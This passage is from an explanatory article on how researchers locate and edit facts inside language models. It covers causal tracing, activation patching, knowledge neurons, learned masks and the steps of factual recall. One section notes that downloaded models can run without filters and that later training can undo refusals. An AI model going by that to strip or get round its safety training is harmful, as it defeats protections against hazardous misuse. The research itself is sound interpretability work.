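# Locating Facts and Hazardous Knowledge in Language Models, and the Knowledge-Graph and Spreading-Activation Analogies

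## What does it mean to say that a fact is stored somewhere in a language model?

A language model is a program that predicts how a given text continues. It picks up a great deal of information about the world from training on large amounts of writing. Most models will complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", although nobody typed that fact in and no file inside the model lists capitals. The answer must come from the numbers that training produced. Localisation is the search for the parts of a model that hold a given piece of knowledge, or that the model needs in order to use it.

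Two older ideas about knowledge, the knowledge graph and spreading activation, influence how people describe this search. A knowledge graph is a network whose nodes are entities and whose labelled links are relations. Spreading activation is the psychological theory that activating one concept in memory partly activates the concepts linked to it. Both make it natural to think that a fact has a location. Whether it has one in a language model depends a good deal on what "has a location" means, and researchers have meant at least three different things by it.

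### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at a token position and adds the result to that vector. The running total at each position is called the residual stream.

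Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to later ones, which is how the vector at "is" comes to contain anything about France. The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron, and also known as the feed-forward layer) processes each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the residual stream after layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

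h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the initial token vector. Everything is a sum, so a later layer can reinforce or cancel what an earlier layer wrote. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary against the final vector and turns the scores into probabilities.

A language model's parameters, or weights, are numbers fixed by training, and they stay the same whatever text the model processes. GPT-J, a model often used in this research, has six billion of them. Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a particular text, and they are gone afterwards. Knowledge that lasts from one conversation to the next has to be in the parameters, but what researchers can watch as the model answers is the activations. "The fact is at layer 15" can therefore be a claim about a weight matrix or about an activation vector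 at that layer, and papers do not always make clear which.

### A fact as a triplet

Researchers usually write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, list symbolic systems that used this format as far back as 1956. It suits experiments because a prompt can supply the subject and relation and leave the model to predict the object. The probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is" gives a rough measure of how firmly the model holds the fact, and rewording the prompt as "France's capital city is" tests whether the result depends on the phrasing. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), researchers applied the same approach to speech. They played models a spoken prompt about France's capital,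 traced which layers affected the answer, and then changed parameters in those layers to move the answer from "Paris" to "Lyon".

Triplets are the experimenter's notation, and using them doesn't imply that the model contains triplets. A person who knows the fact can go from France to Paris and from Paris to France. Whether a model uses the same parameters in both directions is an open empirical question. A model may also derive some answers in several steps instead of recalling them. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, saw a hint of this in their finding that localisation methods tend to pick out areas related to the entity rather than to the whole fact.

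### MLP layers as key-value memories

The most influential idea about where facts sit comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Others had already noticed a formal resemblance between MLP layers and an earlier design for neural memory; Geva and colleagues went on to ask what the memories contained. They had a reason to look there, since MLP layers make up about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. With constant terms left out, the layer computes

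MLP(x) = Σ_i f(k_i · x) v_i

Here x is the vector arriving from the residual stream, and the sum runs over the layer's neurons. Each neuron has two vectors, a key k_i and a value v_i. The key detects a pattern, since the dot product k_i · x is large when x points in the key's direction. In the simplest case, the function f leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron then adds its value to the residual stream in proportion to how strongly x matched the key.

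Suppose a neuron's key matches the vector that the model computes at the token "France", and its value pushes the prediction towards "Paris". The neuron fires at that token, and the layer adds a large multiple of the value. The match is poor at the token "Kenya", so the neuron contributes nothing there. If every fact were stored this way, the layer would be a lookup table with one entry per fact, and many readers understood it that way.

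The experiments support the looser claim that neurons respond to patterns in text, few of which resemble (France, capital, Paris). Geva and colleagues sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each neuron, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes", while more of those in the upper layers concerned meaning, such as text about television shows.

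The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value vector into a ranking of possible next tokens, then checked whether the top token matched the word that actually followed the neuron's strongest trigger. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is thousands of times better than chance (0.0004%), but for most neurons the two still did not match. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's combined prediction differed from the prediction of every neuron in it. So even on the original evidence, an MLP layer's output is usually a blend of hundreds of small contributions. Many newer models complicate the formula further by multiplying each neuron's coefficient by a second, learned term.

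Later work has strengthened the case for storage in MLP layers as a whole more than the case for storage in single neurons. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes the accumulated probing and editing studies as strong evidence that these layers are a site of factual storage. The clearest demonstration comes from a toy model. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), researchers trained a one-layer transformer on made-up statements about books and their authors, then replaced its MLP with a new one built to hold different facts. The model gave the new facts with over 99% accuracy, and its predictions of other words got less than about 3% worse. The facts in this small model were stored in a replaceable part, but a model with dozens of layers has many more places where facts could be stored.

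### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who says "the fact is stored here" may be making any of three claims.

The first meaning, representational localisation, is that the fact can be read from the activations at a particular place in the model. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on those activations. If a probe can recover "Paris" from the layer-15 vector at the token "France", and can do the same for countries that were not in its training data, then the vector contains that information.

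Causal localisation is the claim that intervening at a particular place in the model changes its answer. The researcher alters or replaces some activations while the model runs, without changing its parameters, and measures the effect on the probability of "Paris". The vector at "France" affects the answer if replacing it with the one the model computes for "Italy" makes the model answer "Rome".

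The third claim, and the one an engineer cares about, is editable localisation, which means that changing the parameters at this location changes the fact. After the change, the model should answer "Lyon", even when the question is reworded, and still answer "Rome" for Italy.

A probe can read information from part of a model even when that part has no effect on the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows this with a tiny network that takes in three numbers and has three internal units. The first unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, the second holds the sum of all three, and the third holds the third number alone. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the second unit affects the result. A probe would read the first and third units perfectly, but deleting both would not change the output. The same could be true of "Paris" in a real model. Once attention heads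 have copied it from the position of "France" to the position of "is", the vector at "France" may still contain it but no longer affect the answer.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a full-size model, Google's Gemma-2-9B. They took a probe that separates true statements from false ones and broke its direction down into smaller features. They then instructed the model to answer falsely and deleted some of these features. When they deleted features that the probe relied on and that the model's answer was also sensitive to, the answer flipped on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many features they deleted. Deleting features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6% of answers, and deleting random features flipped 1%. The features that mattered mainly to the probe still had some effect, so the difference is one of degree,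 but a researcher who trusted the probe alone would have picked many of the wrong features.

A vector can also be necessary for an answer even when it would be odd to say that the fact is stored there. If the initial vector for the token "France" is scrambled, the model loses the answer because it can no longer tell which country the question is about. Hernandez and colleagues found that a simple linear map could often get from a subject to the object of a relation when they took the subject's vector after several layers of processing, but did much worse from the initial vector. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activations that changed the predicted count when swapped, although probes recovered little about the count from them.

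Being able to edit a fact at a given place is different from both. Suppose an attention head carries the capital from the country's position to the end of the prompt. Switching it off may ruin the answer for France, but rewriting its parameters to deliver "Lyon" would be a poor plan because the head may also carry Rome and Madrid. An edit can also work at a place with no special connection to the original fact. The residual stream is a sum, so new parameters in one layer can add enough "Lyon" to outweigh a "Paris" that other layers still supply.

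Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts in GPT-J. Causal tracing, a method that corrupts the subject's tokens and restores single activations, placed many of those facts outside the layers that editing methods normally change. Yet edits at every layer tested except the last achieved, on average, more than 96% of the possible gain in the new answer's probability. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar result for truthfulness, a broader behaviour. Well-optimised changes at 16 randomly chosen attention heads often worked as well as changes at the 16 heads a probe had selected. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the model stored the fact or behaviour.

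All three claims also need to specify how much of the model they cover. Retraining all of GPT-J could surely teach it that the capital of France is Lyon, but nobody would call the whole model a location. A claim about location is informative only if the place is small and comparable places do worse. Studies check the second condition less often than the first.

### Why people want a location

The most ordinary reason to locate a fact is to correct it. Facts go out of date, models learn errors, and retraining is slow and expensive, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If (France, capital, Paris) were stored in a specific place, updating it after a change of capital would take a small change to a few parameters. Another reason is privacy, since a model may have memorised somebody's address or medical history, and that person may want the information deleted, not just withheld.

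The case for removal is strongest for hazardous knowledge, which could help someone cause serious harm, such as with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers mostly rely on filters around the model and on training it to refuse. Barez and colleagues note that anyone who downloads a model's parameters can leave the filters off, and that later training can undo refusals while the underlying capability remains. Developers could instead keep dangerous material out of the training data, but that requires control over the training run and a lot of computing power. Finding the knowledge and cutting it out looks attractive for a model that already exists.

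### From a fact to a subject

Hazardous knowledge, however, is not a long list of facts like the one about Paris. A single fact can be tested with one question and a few rewordings, and it has one right answer and an obvious replacement. Everything a model holds about one entity is an intermediate case. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to 100 entities and found that disabling MLP layers reduced the measured effects far more than disabling attention did. Even in this case, the experimenter can build the test around the entity's name.

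A subject such as virology can't be singled out the way a single fact can, because it includes thousands of facts, along with procedures, rules of thumb and the skill of working out why an experiment failed. Much of it is ordinary biology that a medical student needs, and the dangerous part may be a combination of items that are harmless individually. Deleting a fact is also less effective when a model can infer it from what remains.

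Each of the three claims is harder to establish at this scale. There is no replacement answer like "Lyon" to write in, so an edit has to aim at removing an ability, and the absence of an ability is much harder to test than the presence of a new answer. An intervention that ruins the model's answers about dangerous viruses may have damaged its knowledge of viruses in general. A probe that responds to text about pathogens has located the model's recognition of a topic, which a model could have without knowing anything that would help someone make a weapon.

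## How do researchers search for where a fact is stored?

Researchers developed most of their search methods on single facts. They change something inside the model, or calculate what a change would do, and see how it affects the probability of the right answer. The methods differ mainly in what they change, which may be an activation, a neuron or a single parameter. Unless researchers planted the fact at a chosen place, they have no known location to check against, so the result depends heavily on the method's assumptions.

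### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with activations from another run. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, explains it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, where it answers "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and token position with the saved one. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the saved activation carried enough information about the landmark to change the answer. Repeating this for every layer and position produces a map of where in the model patching changes the answer.

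The choice of prompts determines which components the search finds. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare several prompts that could be paired with the Colosseum prompt. Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" picks out components that deal with the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation picks out components that deal with the language. Patching misses any component that does the same work in both runs, even if the answer depends on it.

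### Causal tracing, step by step

The best-known version, causal tracing, comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It needs only one prompt, because random noise creates the contrast. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the procedure is:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and answers "Seattle". The researcher saves all the activations.
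2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back the clean activation at one layer and one token position. The later layers then compute as usual from this mixture.

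Two differences in the probability of the right answer summarise the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

In an invented example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.60 in the restored run. The total effect is 0.80 and the indirect effect of the restored activation is 0.50. Hase and colleagues divide the indirect effect by the total effect, which gives 0.625 here, to compare facts with different starting probabilities. Indirect effects don't have to add up to the total effect. A second activation might also have an indirect effect of 0.50, because a later vector computed from an earlier one can carry the same information.

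Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points before rounding. Restoration worked well in two regions. One was the last few layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, since the vector there is almost the model's output. The other was the middle layers at the last token of the subject, well before the model has to produce an answer. Restoring the residual stream there at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half the total effect. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

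Meng and colleagues strengthened the case for MLP layers with a further test. They restored the clean vector at the subject's last token but froze that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the vector in the lowest layers then no longer worked, while restoring it in higher layers still did. This pattern did not appear when they froze attention outputs instead. The answer therefore seems to depend on what the middle MLP layers do with the subject's vector. Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers take in a representation of the subject and add the subject's properties to the residual stream, and that attention later copies those properties to the end of the prompt.

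The tracing data alone do not establish this proposal, because tracing changes activations and leaves the parameters unchanged. Meng and colleagues tested the claim about storage separately by using an editing method called ROME to rewrite parameters in a middle MLP layer.

Individual facts can also differ considerably from the averages. For a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name. Hase and colleagues found outliers in GPT-J, including facts whose traces peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* that many factual traces lack a clear division between an early MLP region and a late attention region.

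### What the set-up adds to a trace

Noise of this kind gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training data. Meng and colleagues got similar maps with other types of noise, although weak noise did too little damage for tracing to work. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) swapped the subject for a different real one instead of adding noise. On 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear MLP peak around layer 16, while the swap gave hardly any. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with the swap, depending on how many layers they restored together.

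Zhang and Nanda found a possible reason in another task, in which a smaller GPT-2 must complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The right answer here is "Mary". Certain attention heads normally put an average weight of 0.58 on the right name. With noise added, that weight fell to 0.26, and the other name received 0.21. The noise had therefore disrupted the model's method of finding the answer as well as hiding information. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping real words wherever possible, but they don't conclude that results obtained with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping words gave the sharper peak.

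Restoring several layers at once also inflates the measured effect. Meng and colleagues found that restoring one layer's MLP output usually did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together to get their MLP figures. When Zhang and Nanda restored 3, 5 or 10 layers together, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. Several layers may jointly do what none can do alone, or restoring more layers may simply keep corrupted information out. Either way, a peak labelled "layer 17" in such a map reflects the combined effect of layer 17 and its neighbours.

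The special role of the subject's last token, a central part of the original finding, depends partly on how researchers measure effects. Some use probabilities, while others use the gap between the raw scores of the right and wrong answers. With swapped subjects, Zhang and Nanda found that effects at the last token were 4.33 times as large as those at the subject's middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times as large when they measured the score gap.

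All these experiments corrupt the subject. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, added noise to the words that express the relation instead, using GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The strongest effects moved to higher MLP layers and to attention layers in the middle and upper part of the model. They conclude that models store entities and relations separately. A more cautious reading is that the result depends on which words the researcher corrupts. Noise on "France" shows where the model uses the identity of the country and noise on "capital" shows where it uses the relation, but neither locates the whole triplet.

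### Missing parts and backup parts

Restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to bring the answer back. Researchers can also insert a corrupted activation into a clean run, which tests whether the clean activation is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a small example to show why the two tests can disagree. Suppose component C produces the answer only when components A and B both work. Restoring A alone achieves nothing because B is still corrupted, yet corrupting A in a clean run destroys the answer. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A is enough, but corrupting A in a clean run has no effect because B still works.

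When one layer of a language model is disabled, later layers can partly compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied factual prompts in a model with seven billion parameters. They ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. In one example, they disabled layer 18, and layer 20 then contributed more to the right answer than it had before. Some later MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. Both changes reduce the effect of disabling a layer. Training that randomly switches off parts of a model might be expected to produce such backups, but this model was not trained that way.

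An ablation test therefore tends to underrate the part it removes. The drop is usually still large enough to detect, because backups replace only about 70% of the lost contribution, according to an estimate by McGrath and colleagues that Heimersheim and Nanda cite.

Later layers also counteract earlier ones when researchers have not intervened. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The effect of patching one layer therefore includes the next layer's response to the patch. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions. Many of the best-known traces come from GPT-2, so their findings may not apply to newer models.

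### Knowledge neurons

Causal tracing usually points to a group of layers, each with thousands of neurons. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) tried to narrow the search to a handful of neurons. They used BERT, a model that fills in a blank using the text on both sides of it. The version they studied has 12 layers, each with 3,072 MLP neurons.

Their method relies on gradients. The gradient of the answer's probability with respect to a neuron's activation is a slope, the rate at which the probability changes as the activation changes slightly. A slope at one point can mislead. If the probability of "Dublin" is already 0.99, a small change to a helpful neuron may make almost no difference, although switching the neuron off would. Integrated gradients deal with this by adding up slopes along a path from zero to the neuron's normal activation:

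Attr(w) = w̄ × ∫₀¹ [∂P(αw̄) / ∂w] dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and P(αw̄) is the probability of the right answer when the researcher sets the neuron to a fraction α of that value. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps. Because the formula changes only one neuron, the score equals the answer's probability with the neuron at its normal value minus the probability with the neuron at zero. In another invented example, if the probability is 0.42 normally and 0.30 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.12.

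High-scoring neurons might respond to the grammar of a prompt instead of the fact. Dai and colleagues therefore scored neurons on several differently worded prompts for each fact, about nine on average. For each prompt, they selected the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron. They then kept only the neurons selected for most of the prompts, initially at least 70%, and adjusted this cut-off for each relation until the average number of neurons per fact fell between two and five. Their average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact therefore largely reflects this procedure rather than how many neurons BERT uses for a fact.

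Changing the neurons gives better evidence. When Dai and colleagues set a fact's knowledge neurons to zero, the probability of the right answer fell by 29.03% on average. Doubling the neurons' activations raised it by 31.17%. Suppressing neurons selected by how active they were, without using gradients, lowered the probability by only 1.47%, which suggests that a neuron can be very active on a prompt and contribute almost nothing to the answer.

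These changes are relative, however, so a 29% fall would take a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, and the right answer could easily remain the most likely one. Most of the neurons were in BERT's top layers, while Meng and colleagues found their peak in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. These locations are hard to compare directly because Dai and colleagues used a different model and looked only at neurons at the position of the blank, where the model produces its answer. They could not have found a contribution made earlier at the subject's tokens.

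### Do knowledge neurons belong to a particular fact?

Dai and colleagues offered some evidence that they do. Two facts with different relations shared 0.09 neurons on average. On text from the web, the neurons were much more active when a passage contained both the subject and the object of their fact than when it contained only the subject. But two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, roughly 30% of the neurons identified for a typical fact. Some of the neurons behind (Ireland, capital, Dublin) may therefore have more to do with capitals than with Ireland.

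Niu and colleagues raised a deeper doubt by applying the method to grammar. They gave BERT sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" had to agree with a noun. The method identified one neuron for the singular words and another for the plural ones, and by its own measures these were about as well localised as facts. Switching off the plural neuron lowered the probability of other plural words, such as "both" and "several", but also of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun but appears more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues argue that such neurons store patterns of which words go together, and that it is a mistake to call these patterns knowledge.

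The grammar result shows that finding a few high-scoring neurons isn't special evidence of factual storage. It doesn't show on its own that facts are stored elsewhere, because a model could store grammar and facts in similar ways. The effects on the models' outputs were also weak. Suppressing the number neurons changed BERT's choice between the grammatical and ungrammatical word in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests on two larger models in which editing through knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

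Later work has measured specificity more directly. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), which extends the search to models that process images and text, measures both how much suppressing the neurons reduces the target knowledge and how much other knowledge survives. An earlier method did the least damage to other knowledge but also suppressed the target less, which suggests that it did little damage because its neurons had little to do with any particular knowledge.

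### Choosing parameters by gradient

Gradients can also rank a model's parameters. A common recipe takes a measure of error on prompts about the fact, written L, and gives each parameter θ the score

score(θ) = |θ × ∂L/∂θ|

Multiplying a parameter's value by the slope of the error with respect to that parameter estimates how much the error would change if the researcher set the parameter to zero. Attribution patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda mention as a fast approximation for large models, applies the same idea to activations. It multiplies the slope by the difference in the activation between two runs. One backward calculation supplies the slopes for every parameter or activation, whereas real patching requires a separate run for each intervention.

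This shortcut assumes that the slope stays the same throughout the change. It often doesn't, because a slope describes very small changes and deleting a parameter is a large one. A high score also doesn't show that a parameter is specific to the fact, since parameters that help the model produce any fluent English also matter to the sentence about Paris. Researchers can compensate by comparing the scores with those on unrelated text, but they still need to delete or change the selected parameters to confirm the effect. Meng and colleagues compared causal tracing with integrated gradients on their facts and found that the gradients were very sensitive to local detail but didn't reveal the two-region pattern.

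### Learned masks

All the methods so far score components and pick the highest-scoring ones. Researchers can instead use a learned mask to search for a whole set at once. They give every component, or every parameter, a switch, then train the switches while keeping the model's original parameters fixed. Each switch can take values between 0 and 1 during training, which allows small adjustments. At the end, the researchers round each switch to on or off.

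The training target can require that removing the selected set ruin the model's answers about the chosen fact (necessity) but leave its other answers unchanged (specificity). It can also require that the selected set still produce the right answer when the rest of the model is ablated (sufficiency). A penalty on the size of the set keeps the search from selecting most of the model.

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, use all of these except sufficiency in their main method. They minimise

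L = λ₁L_suppress + λ₂L_facts + λ₃L_text + λ₄L_size

where the λs set the weight of each term. The first term is small when the model, without the selected parameters, spreads its prediction about the chosen facts evenly over the vocabulary. The next two are small when its predictions about other facts and ordinary text stay close to those of the original model. The last grows with the number of selected parameters.

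Bayazit and colleagues applied this to sets of 11 to 40 related triplets, such as (cafe, IsA, restaurant), in models of the GPT-2 family. They measured perplexity, which rises as the probability of the right word falls. In the smallest model, on seven sets of triplets, the masks removed about 1.4% of the eligible parameters. Average perplexity on the chosen facts rose by 591 from a baseline of 162, but hardly changed on other facts or ordinary text. Removing the same number of random parameters raised perplexity on the chosen facts by only 24. The result also held for 20 wordings that the training hadn't used. Masks over whole neurons did worse because they damaged other facts more than removing random neurons did.

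The specificity of a mask depends on what the researcher chose to protect. When Bayazit and colleagues dropped the training term that protects other facts, training found a much smaller set of parameters whose removal destroyed the chosen facts. Perplexity on other facts rose by about 1,700, while ordinary text was still almost unaffected. The mask had apparently removed parameters that the model uses for answers of this kind in general. A mask trained with all the terms could do similar damage to some kind of knowledge that nobody put in the protected set.

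When Bayazit and colleagues trained masks for the same facts from different random starting points, the masks selected sets of parameters that overlapped by only 3% to 4%. Each set passed the test of necessity, so passing it doesn't show that a set is the only place where the model stores those facts. Removing three sets together raised perplexity on the chosen facts by 1,984 on average, compared with 379 for one set, but it also began to harm the model's knowledge of other facts.

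### The methods side by side

| Method | Unit | Evidence gained | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing with noise | Activation at a layer and token position, often over several layers | Restoring it is enough to recover some of the answer's probability | Noise creates abnormal inputs, and wide windows exaggerate peaks |
| Patching between two real prompts | Activation of a layer, attention head or neuron | It carries information that differs between the prompts | Misses whatever the prompts have in common |
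| Ablation | Layer, attention head or neuron | The answer suffers without it | Backup components hide part of the loss |
| Knowledge neurons | Single MLP neurons | Changing them shifts the answer's probability across several wordings | The answer often survives, and the same method finds neurons for grammar |
| Gradient ranking | Single parameters or activations | A quick estimate of which changes would matter | The estimate can fail for large changes, and general-purpose parameters score highly |
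| Learned masks | A set of parameters or components | Removing the set damages the chosen facts and spares the protected ones | Different runs select different sets, and unprotected knowledge may suffer |

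## What happens inside a model when it recalls a fact?

To explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, researchers need to know what each part of the model contributes and in what order, not just which layers matter. Later studies usually start from the account that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*.

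Geva and colleagues studied about 1,200 prompts in each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. One was "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple". According to the researchers, recall takes three steps. Early MLP layers first add a wide range of information about Beats Music to the vector at "Music", the subject's last token. Information about the relation, ownership, then reaches the vector at "by", where the model produces its answer. Finally, attention heads in later layers use the relation to pick out "Apple" from the vector at "Music" and write it into the vector at "by".

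### Enriching the subject

These models process each token using only the text up to that point. The vector at "Music" is therefore the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the company's owner or its headquarters. For the answer to be available at this token, the model has to gather information there without access to the question.

To see what such vectors contain, Geva and colleagues scored every token in the vocabulary against them, as the model does with its final vector. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They measured what share of the top 50 tokens, excluding common words, also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the subject's last token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the subject's initial token vectors scored only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL, so most of the information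 must come from later processing. However, the measure captures association rather than truth. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

The MLP layers supply most of the related tokens. When Geva and colleagues set the MLP outputs at the subject's last token to zero for ten layers in a row, starting early in the model, the share of related tokens fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. In the Beats Music prompt, one of the neurons that contributed most was in layer 20, and its value vector promoted "Technologies", "Apple" and "iPod".

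### Cutting the connections

Only attention moves information between token positions, so it must carry whatever "by" receives from the rest of the prompt. Geva and colleagues tested these connections with a method they call attention knockout. An attention head gives each available position a weight, which it computes as

weights = softmax(scores + M)

where softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. M is normally 0 for the current position and all earlier ones. Setting it to −∞ for one of them makes that position's weight exactly zero, so the head can take nothing from it. Causal tracing looks for activations that can restore an answer, while attention knockout looks for the connections that the answer depends on.

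Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to chosen tokens, for every head in several neighbouring layers at once (nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J). Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45% at the peak. This peak came in earlier layers than the subject's, whether the prompt mentioned the subject or the relation first.

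The 60% figure partly reflects how heavily GPT-style models depend on the first token of a text, whatever it is, because the subject often comes first. When Geva and colleagues left the connection to the first token in place, the largest fall for the subject was 40%, although both peaks remained. In another test on GPT-2 XL, they left only one of the subject's tokens connected. The answer usually survived if that token was the subject's last, but otherwise the answer typically lost between 50% and 100% of its probability.

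Knockout can also miss information that has already moved. If a lower layer has copied information about Beats Music to "owned", the last position can still get it from there. Cutting attention in several layers at once reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### Extracting the answer

The subject's vector contains many candidate answers, and the model has to output one. Geva and colleagues recorded an extraction whenever the top token in an attention layer's output at the last position matched the model's final answer. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J. The same test on MLP layers gave 31.3% and 41%. Attention is therefore the main route, but in GPT-2 XL the test found no extraction by attention for almost a third of the correct answers.

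The heads do more than copy the strongest candidate. At the layers where extraction happened, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average when roughly 50,000 tokens were scored against the subject's vector, but it ranked first in the attention output. Extraction also depends on the earlier enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers the subject's vectors from an early layer instead, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

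Some of the knowledge appears to be in the attention heads' own parameters. Geva and colleagues found a head whose parameters link one of the subject's tokens to the answer for 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. One head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL maps "iPod" to "Apple". Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least 10% of prompts, and their parameters contained hundreds of such pairs. These counts come from comparing parameters with vocabulary tokens, which only approximates what a head does, but they are evidence against the idea that MLP layers hold all the facts.

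Newer models show a similar sequence. Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, added noise to the subject, the relation or both in the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which have 32 layers each. They then restored single activations, as in causal tracing. The activations that mattered for the subject and the relation were mostly at the subject and relation tokens respectively, in the first half of the model. When both were noisy, the activations that could restore the answer were at the last token, from about layer 15 onwards.

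### A lookup that resists explanation

The three-step account doesn't explain how the early MLP layers get from a name to facts about the person. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain this at the level of neurons in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They chose a narrow task, in which the open model Pythia 2.8B names the sport of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Names suit this purpose because each token is ambiguous on its own. Many people are called Michael or Jordan, so the model has to combine the two tokens to recall that Michael Jordan plays basketball.

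The Google DeepMind team reduced the model to the parts this task needs. Layers 0 and 1 combine the tokens of the name at its last token. The MLP layers from 2 to 6 turn the combination into a vector from which the sport is easy to read, and heads in later layers, especially one in layer 16, pass the sport to the end of the prompt. When the team replaced everything after the lookup with a simple linear classifier built from that head's parameters, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. They also removed the text before the name and all attention from layer 2 onwards. Accuracy was still 85% when they read the sport after layer 6, and up to 94% when they included more MLP layers, compared with about 33% for guessing among three sports. The model evidently looks up an athlete's sport as soon as it processes the name, whether or not the prompt asks about sport, which supports the enrichment step.

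The team had much less success explaining the five MLP layers. Their simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons detect whole names. A neuron can do this by adding 1 for "Michael" and 1 for "Jordan", subtracting 1, and turning negative results into zero. It outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith. One neuron could detect several athletes' names, so the model would need fewer neurons.

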